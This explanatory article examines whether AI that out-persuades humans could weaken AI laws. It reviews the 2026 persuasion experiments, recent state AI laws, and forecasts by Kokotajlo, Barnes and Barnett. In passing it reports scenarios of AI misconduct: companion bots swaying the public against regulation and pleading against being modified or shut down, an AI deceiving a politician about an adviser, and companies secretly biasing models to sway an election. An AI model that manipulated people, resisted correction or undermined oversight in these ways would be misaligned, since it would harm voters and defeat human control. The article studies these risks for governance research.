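# Could highly persuasive AI undermine the laws that restrict AI?

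## What is super-persuasive AI, and why do AI laws depend on public support?

Super-persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes people's minds more effectively than the best human persuaders do. It need not be irresistible or superintelligent (substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). AI regulation consists of binding public rules on building or using AI, from duties to disclose information to an outright ban on training larger models. These rules depend on agreement because legislators have to vote for them, officials have to apply them, and voters choose many of the people in both groups. Persuasion on a large enough scale could therefore stop an AI law from passing, or weaken an existing one, without anyone breaking a rule.

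### Three strengths of persuasion

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person can in principle resist. This definition includes both open argument from evidence and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a sharp line between the two, since a persuader can state only true facts but select them to favor one side.

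"Superhuman persuasion" can mean any of three levels of ability. An AI could be more persuasive than the average person. It could be more persuasive than the best human experts, such as champion debaters or professional canvassers. Or it could persuade almost anyone to believe or do almost anything.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its early plan for tracking dangerous capabilities, contained a roughly similar scale. A "medium" model was as persuasive as typical human content, such as a newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen individual. A "high" model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", though the scale gave no example of one. A "critical" model could "convince almost anyone" to act against their own natural interest. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks this way and said it would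 handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. By then its recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

The argument that persuasive AI could undermine AI laws requires, at most, AI that is more persuasive than human experts. Defeating a law doesn't require converting all its supporters. A bill that would pass by 51 votes to 48 fails if two supporters change sides. A campaign against the bill needs to be somewhat more persuasive than the human advocates on the other side with the people closest to changing their minds. Even an AI as persuasive as an average person might be enough if it held a great many conversations; OpenAI compared its "medium" level to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

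Much of the disagreement about super-persuasive AI comes from people who imagine it as irresistible. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about how an AI might gain power, recounts one such dispute. The essayist's friend objected that people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks, and that society pushes back. This is a good objection to the idea of an AI that controls minds the way a hacker controls a computer. The essay's reply was that an AI would need only the abilities of figures such as Lenin or Bonaparte, who took power even though people resisted them. In the comments, one reader compared AI with the cult leader Charles Manson, and another imagined a likeable chatbot of no great intelligence that gets talented people to work together.

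Public statements about AI persuasion often don't specify how strong it would be, either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as Smartprix's *Sam Altman Expresses Concerns About AI's Superhuman Persuasion Abilities* reported. His words could describe either an AI that beats the best debaters or one that nobody can resist.

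Some doubts about super-persuasive AI remain. Jones and Bergen raised the possibility that language models would never improve on the best messages that advertisers and campaigners already write, or that messages from both sides would cancel out. Researchers have since tested AI against expert persuaders, and the results favour AI, at least in text conversation.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

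The usual design has five steps:

1. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns them at random either to a persuader or to a control group.
3. Each participant has a text conversation.
4. Participants rate the same statement again.
5. The researchers compare the average rating of those who met the persuader with the average rating of the control group.

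The difference in step 5 is the persuasive effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured it this way across 707 political issues.

Researchers need a control group to estimate how much ratings would have changed without the persuasion. Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement "Large AI developers should have to pass a yearly safety audit", and their average is 60. Half then talk with an AI that argues against audits, while the other half, the control group, chat with an AI about holidays. Afterwards the audit group averages 51 and the control group averages 59. The persuasive effect is 59 − 51 = 8 points against audits. The audit group's average fell by 9 points, but 1 of those points would probably have been lost anyway, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice.

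Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them. If participants could choose their conversation, those who chose to discuss audits might be people whose views were already shifting.

The same numbers illustrate how far apart the three strengths are. Suppose a champion debater, arguing against audits under the same conditions, produces an effect of 5 points. The AI, with its effect of 8 points, is then super-persuasive. An irresistible AI would drive nearly everyone's rating to 0, an effect of almost 59 points. An AI could therefore beat every human expert in an experiment and still be far from irresistible.

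An average also doesn't show whether everyone shifted a little or a few people changed sides completely, since either could produce an effect of 8 points. Somebody who goes from 90 to 82 still supports audits and would probably vote the same way, so it helps to know how many people crossed from one side to the other. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted these people alongside the average effect in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

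To find out which strength an AI has reached, researchers also need human persuaders to do the same task. The 2026 experiments used 132 ordinary online workers, 87 people from about the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and two groups of experts. The experts were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so lack of effort would be unlikely to explain a loss to the AI.

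This kind of design measures persuasion between strangers, in text, among people who signed up for a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would not opt into these conversations may respond differently. Researchers also cannot tell from a rating taken straight after a chat whether the change will last until an election. To find out, they have to contact the participants again weeks or months later.

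### Four current AI laws

The laws at stake are recent, and as of December 2026 several of their main duties have yet to begin.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets similar duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and generally gives them 72 hours to report an incident, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) sets out.
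- Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates from January 2028.
- The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans certain uses of AI and phases in duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, some of which the EU has postponed.

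### The five stages of a law

After a law is signed, it still needs funding, detailed rules and officials who carry it out, and later governments have to leave it in place. Different people make the decisions at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who must keep consenting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage | Legislators vote for a bill and, in the United States, a governor or president signs it | A majority in each chamber; the governor or president |
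| Funding | A budget pays for staff and expertise | The legislators who vote on each budget; the executive who proposes it |
| Rule-writing | An agency turns general duties into deadlines, forms and definitions | Agency heads and their staff; judges, if a company sues |
| Enforcement | Officials inspect, investigate, fine and go to court | The attorney general or agency head; judges |
| Amendment or repeal | Later lawmakers keep, change or remove the law | Each new legislature and executive; for a state law, Congress as well |

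AI bills can take a long time to pass, and they can fail late in the process. SB 315 entered the Illinois legislature in January 2025, and the governor signed it in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A comparable bill in Utah cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House had no vote in Utah, but it could affect the outcome by influencing people who did.

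New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after agreeing changes with the legislature, because she objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, according to the text on the New York State Senate's website.

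Enforcement also depends on funding, which gets less attention. New York has made a new office within its Department of Financial Services responsible for the RAISE Act, and the office will need staff who can tell a serious safety framework from an empty one. A research centre at Binghamton University, which started with $55 million in donations and capital, will help review the frameworks. If later budgets left the office with too few qualified staff, companies would still file documents, but nobody would have time to read them.

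The rules an agency writes determine how much a legal duty requires in practice. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that large developers in New York must regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. The department's guidance currently makes those submissions quarterly, and a department less willing to do this work might require less. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a company's framework to cover such subjects as "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and someone must still judge whether a given framework covers them well enough.

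Enforcement of an AI law can depend on a single elected official. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, which carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's attorney general, who is also elected, announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

At the last stage, after a law has passed, legislators can still weaken or override it. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law based on notices, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress could also pass a national law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. It had passed no comprehensive AI law by the start of December 2026, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption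 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether such a law should displace the states' rules.

Inaction tends to protect a law from repeal but can weaken its enforcement. Repealing a law takes a majority, so a divided legislature tends to leave it in place. But enforcing it takes continuing effort, and an official who loses interest can let the law lapse in practice without a vote. A law's political durability is its capacity to survive changes of government, lobbying and shifts in opinion without being repealed or made ineffective. It depends on both the legislature keeping the law and officials enforcing it.

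Voters decide almost none of this directly, but they choose many of the people who do. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, writes that democratic governments "depend on persuasion to gain and maintain authority". In an NBC exit poll during the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This measures salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote, but not which side they took. The same elections brought new attorneys general to power in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

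Public opinion affects some official decisions more than others. The Utah bill failed in the winter because the White House opposed it, but Doug Fiefia, who wrote it, then beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, though many things besides AI affect a primary. Agency staff and appointed judges never face voters, so a change in public opinion reaches them slowly, through the politicians who appoint them or set their budgets. A persuader who could talk to them directly would not have to wait for an election.

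## How does the argument run, and who has made it?

No well-known work sets out the whole argument that persuasive AI could undermine AI laws. Its parts appear in essays and forum posts written since about 2020, most of which discuss what persuasive AI might do to society in general. Put in order, the parts form four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI laws last, and officials enforce them, only while voters, legislators and officials keep supporting them.
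2. AI that can shift this support arrives before the AI that lawmakers want to prevent.
3. Somebody with a motive to weaken the laws uses persuasive AI to do it.
4. Defenses, including persuasion by the laws' supporters, do not cancel the effect.
5. The laws therefore weaken when they matter most, as dangerous AI comes within reach.

### What would make a premise false?

The premise that a law needs continuing support is the easiest to defend, since Colorado's legislature replaced its AI Act two years after passing it. The premise would be false if a law could sustain itself, and some laws come fairly close. A treaty that takes years to leave can outlast a long period of unpopularity, though its inspectors still need funding. The premise would also matter less if public support made no difference. But *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a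 technology founder new to AI safety, suggests that an organized public may be what keeps any safeguard in place against industry lobbying. If that is right, a campaign against a law could succeed by making its supporters lose interest, without changing their minds.

AI might never become persuasive enough to shift support for a law, or it might do so only once it is also superintelligent. In the second case persuasion would hardly matter by itself, because a superintelligent AI could cause a disaster in many other ways. Whether persuasive AI arrives first matters only for laws against AI that does not exist yet, such as a ban on superintelligence. If a law covers harms that today's AI already causes, persuasive AI could undermine it at any time while the law is in force.

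The premise about motive is true if even one actor with access to the best persuaders wants to weaken the laws and doesn't fear getting caught. AI companies disagree about how strict the laws should be. According to reporting quoted by the technology blog Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to support tighter restrictions. The forum post *ai company insiders can bias models for election* describes a less direct motive. A party or candidate could promise a company favorable regulation if it secretly adjusted its models to persuade voters. The company would get a weaker law by helping to elect the people who write it, and its models would never have to mention AI law.

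Defenses might work if both sides had equally good AI, or if people learned to discount whatever a chatbot told them. Burtell and Woodside (2023), two Yale researchers who warned that persuasive AI could contribute to a loss of human control, concluded that none of the remedies they examined was completely reliable. An imperfect defense can still be good enough. Suppose opponents' AI lowers support for a law by 8 points, supporters' AI raises it by 6, and the two effects add up. Support would fall by 2 points, which could defeat the law in a close vote but probably not otherwise.

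Persuasive AI would still affect lawmaking if it argued equally well for both sides. People who hear two excellent cases may stay divided, which would probably protect existing laws but make new bills harder to pass.

The conclusion also depends on a fifth, unstated premise that nothing else, such as a frightening accident, raises support for the laws faster than persuasion lowers it.

### From argument machines to companion bots

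Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, imagined systems that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. Anyone who joined a discussion would then risk having their values "hijacked". His list of unusual ways for AI to go wrong also included AI-powered propaganda that "makes all humans effectively insane". *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) opens with these remarks and a reply from another forum member, Benquo, who asked whether most people already live in such a world. If so, they might sensibly ignore clever arguments and judge speakers by whether they seem friendly. That habit would protect people from manipulation but also make them harder to reach with a sound argument for an AI law.

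Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, described six kinds of persuasion tool, including feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. He thought these tools could become powerful before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. He reasoned that persuasion does not require general intelligence, and that software can learn from millions of conversations with similar people, whereas past propagandists had slow and unreliable feedback. He also thought small gains mattered, and said a coach that made requests 30 percent more likely to succeed would be "a big deal".

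Kokotajlo expected society to become only somewhat worse at working out what is true, because progress would "probably be gradual and slow" and defenses would improve as well. He gave a 5 percent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend. When a reader asked which defenses he had in mind, he mentioned debate, searchable records of past conversations and Wikipedia, but added that the balance had recently seemed to be shifting the wrong way. He linked the problem to AI laws only indirectly, arguing that people who reason worse together would find it harder to notice and solve "AI safety and governance problems" and would have less time to do it.

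Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organization METR, made the most explicit connection to regulation in *Risks from AI persuasion*, a late-2021 report that drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She described pessimistic, central and optimistic scenarios for the next five and ten years. Ten years into the pessimistic scenario, when a government threatens "unfavorable regulation", AI companies "use their widespread companion bots to sway public opinion", and users feel sorry for a companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down".

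Barnes left AI-powered campaigning against AI laws out of her central scenario, in which governments ban AI personas that promote conspiracy theories or ask for money. She presents it as a possibility if things go badly, and gives no probability for it. She also thought the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from more familiar alignment failures.

A commenter on Barnes's report doubted that companies would need to do anything to turn chatbots against regulation. In five separate conversations, the commenter asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, for its opinion of a bill to stop chatbots from persuading people. Its answers supported regulation twice, opposed it twice and were confused once. The commenter argued that if chatbots start out divided like this, and users reward the ones that plead movingly for themselves, chatbots could end up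 denouncing such bills without anybody having planned it. Five chats with an old model are very weak evidence for this.

By early 2023, other writers were worried about AI's use in lobbying. *AI and Political Lobbying* (2023), on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argued that AI could do a lobbyist's work faster and more cheaply. Speed matters because public opinion and media narratives can harden quickly. The same blog's *Defending against AI Lobbyists* (2023) reported that an AI had written a letter to *The New York Times* opposing regulation of its own technology, in response to an essay by the blog's writers. The letter shows that such material was already easy to produce, but not that it changed anyone's mind. The blog's writers thought the problem was the people who would use the technology.

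In October 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion before superhuman general intelligence. He did not mention laws, adding only that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he discussed why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. Accidental persuasion would be another way to reach the same outcome, without a motive.

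Later posts on LessWrong argued that AI would need only a modest advantage. One writer, as described earlier, pointed to Lenin and Bonaparte. Another imagined a busy politician whose AI gives him good advice for months, then falsely tells him that a longtime adviser is undermining him. He believes it because the AI has so often been right. A commenter objected that the politician was relying on a competent adviser, and that persuasive skill mattered little. The commenter also said that human advisers have biases too, and democracies have survived them. Both writers were concerned with AI gaining power or misleading officials, so applying their reasoning to AI laws goes beyond what they argued.

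The table separates what these authors wrote from what the full argument adds.

| Step | Closest statement | What the reconstruction adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI laws need continuing support | *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, about an organized public | The same dependence for budgets, rule-writing and enforcement |
| Persuasive AI arrives first | Kokotajlo and *Risks from AI persuasion*, about AGI or strategic AI | Arrival before whatever AI a particular law is supposed to prevent |
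| Somebody uses it against AI laws | *Risks from AI persuasion*, in the pessimistic scenario | The claim that this will happen |
| Defenses do not cancel it | Burtell and Woodside, about persuasion in general | The claim that defenses fail in disputes over AI laws |
| The laws weaken when they matter most | Kokotajlo, about society's ability to solve governance problems | The entire conclusion about laws |

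### Barnett's case that regulation will tighten

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, argued the opposite in late 2023. He expected governments to adopt broad safety rules as companies released more powerful systems, then to tighten and extend them as capabilities grew and the public became more afraid of losing control. He criticized "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", common in stories about AI disaster, that society will hardly react until it is too late. He wrote that the assumption made sense if a small team would build a dangerous AI in a basement and lose control of it within weeks, but he thought this scenario had come to look very unlikely.

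Barnett pointed out how much had happened in 2023 while AI was still fairly harmless. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a safety summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement that warned of extinction. He gave three reasons to expect more of the same:

- People think ahead, and they often take advice from well-informed experts.
- AI capabilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to demonstrate failures and governments time to adjust.
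- AI safety, including not being killed by AI, is a natural thing for people to care about.

He estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements to test the most powerful models for deception. Testers could place a model in a simulation and observe its behavior, or use a second model as a lie detector. He worried most that governments would act hastily and badly. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties. The act made it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for people who infringed no copyright.

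Later events support part of this. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced models. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois added outside audits, roughly as Barnett expected. The EU now requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. But Barnett's worry about drafting applies to this duty, which depends heavily on one definition and whose scope remains legally uncertain, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

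National politics in the United States went the other way. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the remaining federal measures are mostly voluntary, according to *Belief* (2026), a blog post on the case for federal regulation. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, Colorado has narrowed its Act, and the EU has postponed some duties. These reversals happened without super-persuasive AI, and they show that more capable AI does not automatically lead to stricter rules, because much depends on who holds office. Barnett's forecast about deception tests has not been settled. The state laws rely mainly on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and fall well short of what he described.

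Barnett's first two reasons could also work in favor of persuasive AI. If politicians take advice from experts, whoever supplies that advice has influence, and AI may increasingly supply it. If capabilities grow gradually, AI will be very persuasive for a long time before it is superintelligent. Barnes said that some of her scenarios mattered only if AI progress was relatively slow, since companions and assistants would need several years to spread. Kokotajlo likewise thought that people who considered a sudden leap less likely than he did should take more interest in persuasion tools. Barnett did not discuss AI that argues against regulation, but the gradual progress he expected would give such AI the most time to influence policy.

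The third reason has held up better, judging by how many voters in the November 2026 exit poll were thinking about AI. But people who care about a subject can still be open to arguments about it.

Barnett's essay includes a disagreement about whether visible harm from AI would sway the public faster than persuasive AI could. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had written a story about the coming decades in which AI causes billions of dollars of damage and the news moves on within days, as it does after an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that people understand oil spills, and that a new, poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them far more. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point.

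A disaster's effect on a law depends on what people conclude from it. News of the disaster reaches everyone at once, faster than any chatbot could persuade them, but persuaders can influence those conclusions for months after the headlines have gone. They might blame one careless company and say that existing rules would have been enough. Persuasion can also cause a scandal itself. Barnes expected a lot of outrage if evidence of AI-powered political persuasion came out, but she doubted that outrage would solve the problem, because the uproar over Facebook had led to fact-checking that she did not think had clearly improved anything.

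So far, AI's ability to persuade has not been enough to stop AI laws. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in the same year that Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive in text than expert debaters and canvassers. To affect a law, somebody would have to use such a system on enough of the people who can influence it, at a time when no recent disaster was increasing their support for the law.

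### The timing puzzle

A law that stopped AI development in a country before anyone had built a strongly persuasive model would seem to avoid this threat, because there would be no such model to argue for lifting the ban. An international agreement that capped the size of training runs might achieve the same thing if it came early enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, has drafted such an agreement. But a cap on new training runs might not stop a developer from making an existing model more persuasive through post-training, which is further training of a finished model toward a chosen behavior. Developers in countries outside the agreement could also continue their work.

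A law proposed after persuasive AI exists has no such protection. Its supporters have to get it through a legislature while their opponents can already use the AI, and the bill can fail before it restricts anything.

A law that bans superintelligence but leaves persuasive models in use is the hardest to protect from AI persuasion. It might be the easiest kind of ban to pass, because people could keep the chatbots they like. But the better the ban works, the longer AI stays highly persuasive without becoming superintelligent. If it held for 20 years, voters would be exposed to persuasive AI for 20 years, and each new legislature could repeal it. Laws that require only disclosure and audits have the same weakness, because they let companies keep releasing more persuasive models.

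Without a ban, the length of this period depends on the technology, and Barnes tried to estimate it. She asked whether about $100 million of effort, on top of ordinary AI progress, could produce persuasive AI at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. She considered three systems:

| System | What Barnes meant | Her probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly competent persuader | After talking to it for as long as they like, about half of people trust it over other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
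| Companion bot | After some months, about half of people have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant bot | About half of people turn to it before their friends for advice they cannot check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". She expected a gap because a conversation lasts minutes or hours and its result is quick to measure, while a plan that takes years gives a developer far less to train on.

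A one-year gap would be short for legislation. SB 315 took about 18 months from introduction to signature, and Colorado's Act lasted two years before it was replaced. A year of strong persuasion might be enough to stall a pending bill or win one election. Turning the public against an established law and then getting it repealed would probably take longer than the gap, unless the law itself had extended the gap.

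AI already outperforms expert persuaders in text conversation, but a ban passed today could still come before AI that does so in other settings or whose influence on people lasts for years.

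## How persuasive is AI today, compared with people?

Most of the evidence that AI outperforms expert persuaders in text conversation comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which left them less room to pick out striking results afterwards.

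### Earlier contests

In older experiments, AI was about as persuasive as people, or somewhat more so. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, held 600 short online debates and found no clear difference between OpenAI's GPT-4 and human opponents. GPT-4 was more persuasive only when it had personal details about the other person, such as age, education and politics. With those details, it outperformed humans 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties.

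*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with people who were paid for successful persuasion, since people with nothing to gain might not try very hard. In 67.5 percent of cases, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for, compared with 59.9 percent for the paid humans. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. Claude became less persuasive as the ten-question quiz went on, but the humans did not.

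Experienced debaters were harder to beat. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched 20 of them against Meta's Llama 3.1 in 100 formal debates, and the model won 51.2 percent.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a persuader, without knowing whether it was human or AI. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research.

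The tournament winners and the debaters had a financial reason to beat the AI. For each conversation, they earned £15 multiplied by the ratio of their persuasive effect to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50. The debaters averaged about £8.50.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
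| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice during the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last two columns add up to an effect of about 13 points for AI, whichever group it was compared with. Even its smallest lead, over the debaters, is statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1 points. Skill matters among humans, since the debaters were almost twice as persuasive as random laypeople. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners, perhaps because arguing about policy by text is unlike canvassers' usual work.

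A group average could hide a few very persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. They made 318 estimates, counting debaters twice if they took part in both experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's average in those experiments.

AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and larger still among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. The lead was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. This difference may be partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement.

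Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. A campaign against an AI law would have to win over the law's supporters, and these results suggest that AI's advantage over human campaigners would be greatest with them.

### Donations to charity

Changing a survey answer costs people nothing, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could also persuade them to donate money. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

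The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI did better than the canvassers because the share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more.

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, put this lead at 10.8 pence, the figure Clark quoted in *Import AI 462*. Its title also made a broader claim, that AI systems "out-persuade expert humans". The November 2026 version added "in text-based dialogue" to the title.

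Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organization Forethought, that the donation result is overstated because the sums were fractions of a pound. People may well give away a small windfall more readily than their own savings, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low. Still, the result shows that AI has an advantage in changing at least one thing people do, as well as what they say.

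Getting people to act politically might still need a different approach. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effect on people's attitudes did not predict its effect on their behavior. In that work, conversations packed with information also did less to get people to act politically. An AI that persuades someone that safety audits are a bad idea may not persuade them to write to a legislator.

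### Why AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues trace AI's advantage to how much information it can fit into a conversation. Their explanation has three steps:

1. AI writes more, and faster. Its average reply was 294 words long and began in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.
2. Longer replies contain more claims that somebody could check, such as a statistic or the result of a past policy. AI made about 37 of these per conversation.
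3. Conversations with more claims change people's minds more.

AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, while even debaters whom the researchers had coached wrote fewer than 300. Both figures come from multiplying averages.

The coaching tested whether people could learn to do what AI does. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written instead. They then argued the same issues again for the same rewards.

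After coaching, the debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, without pooling several experiments.)

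The researchers then slowed the AI down to the debaters' pace. It had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to around 51 words. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day with a formula:

requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 61 halfway through, the formula would give a target of (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words for the remaining conversations, which would bring the model's overall average to 51.

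The slowed AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). In the same experiment, the unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed version. Conversations with the slowed AI had as many exchanges as those with the unrestricted AI, so shorter conversations cannot explain the drop.

Slowing the AI mostly reduced the information it gave. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. People rated the slowed AI's arguments almost 12 points weaker, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by about the same amount. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the slowed AI more humanlike.

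Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

This is good evidence that speed and length matter, because the researchers changed them deliberately and kept everything else about the AI the same. The evidence about claims is weaker because it is a correlation, and a 50-word message also leaves less room to explain a point or answer the other person's worries. The coached debaters are also hard to fit into the explanation. The paper reports that they made 1.6 extra claims, a 54 percent increase, which implies between four and five claims per conversation.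 The slowed AI made more than twice as many and only tied with them, so something other than the number of claims must have helped the debaters or held the slowed AI back.

It is also unclear why claims persuade. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also assume that a long list means a strong case, without considering each claim. If so, a weak case against an AI law could persuade people if it contained many claims.

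The 2026 experiments did not support Liu and colleagues' suggestion that AI persuades by sounding more certain than people do. AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for this did not reduce its lead. The humans said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening in 71 percent of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those based on facts.

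Personal data may also matter less than the GPT-4 debates suggested. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) notes that tailoring messages to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference in the large 2025 study of 707 political issues. If so, a persuasion campaign would be easier to run because it wouldn't need detailed files on voters.

### True and false claims

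False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the claims from each conversation and check them by searching the web. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

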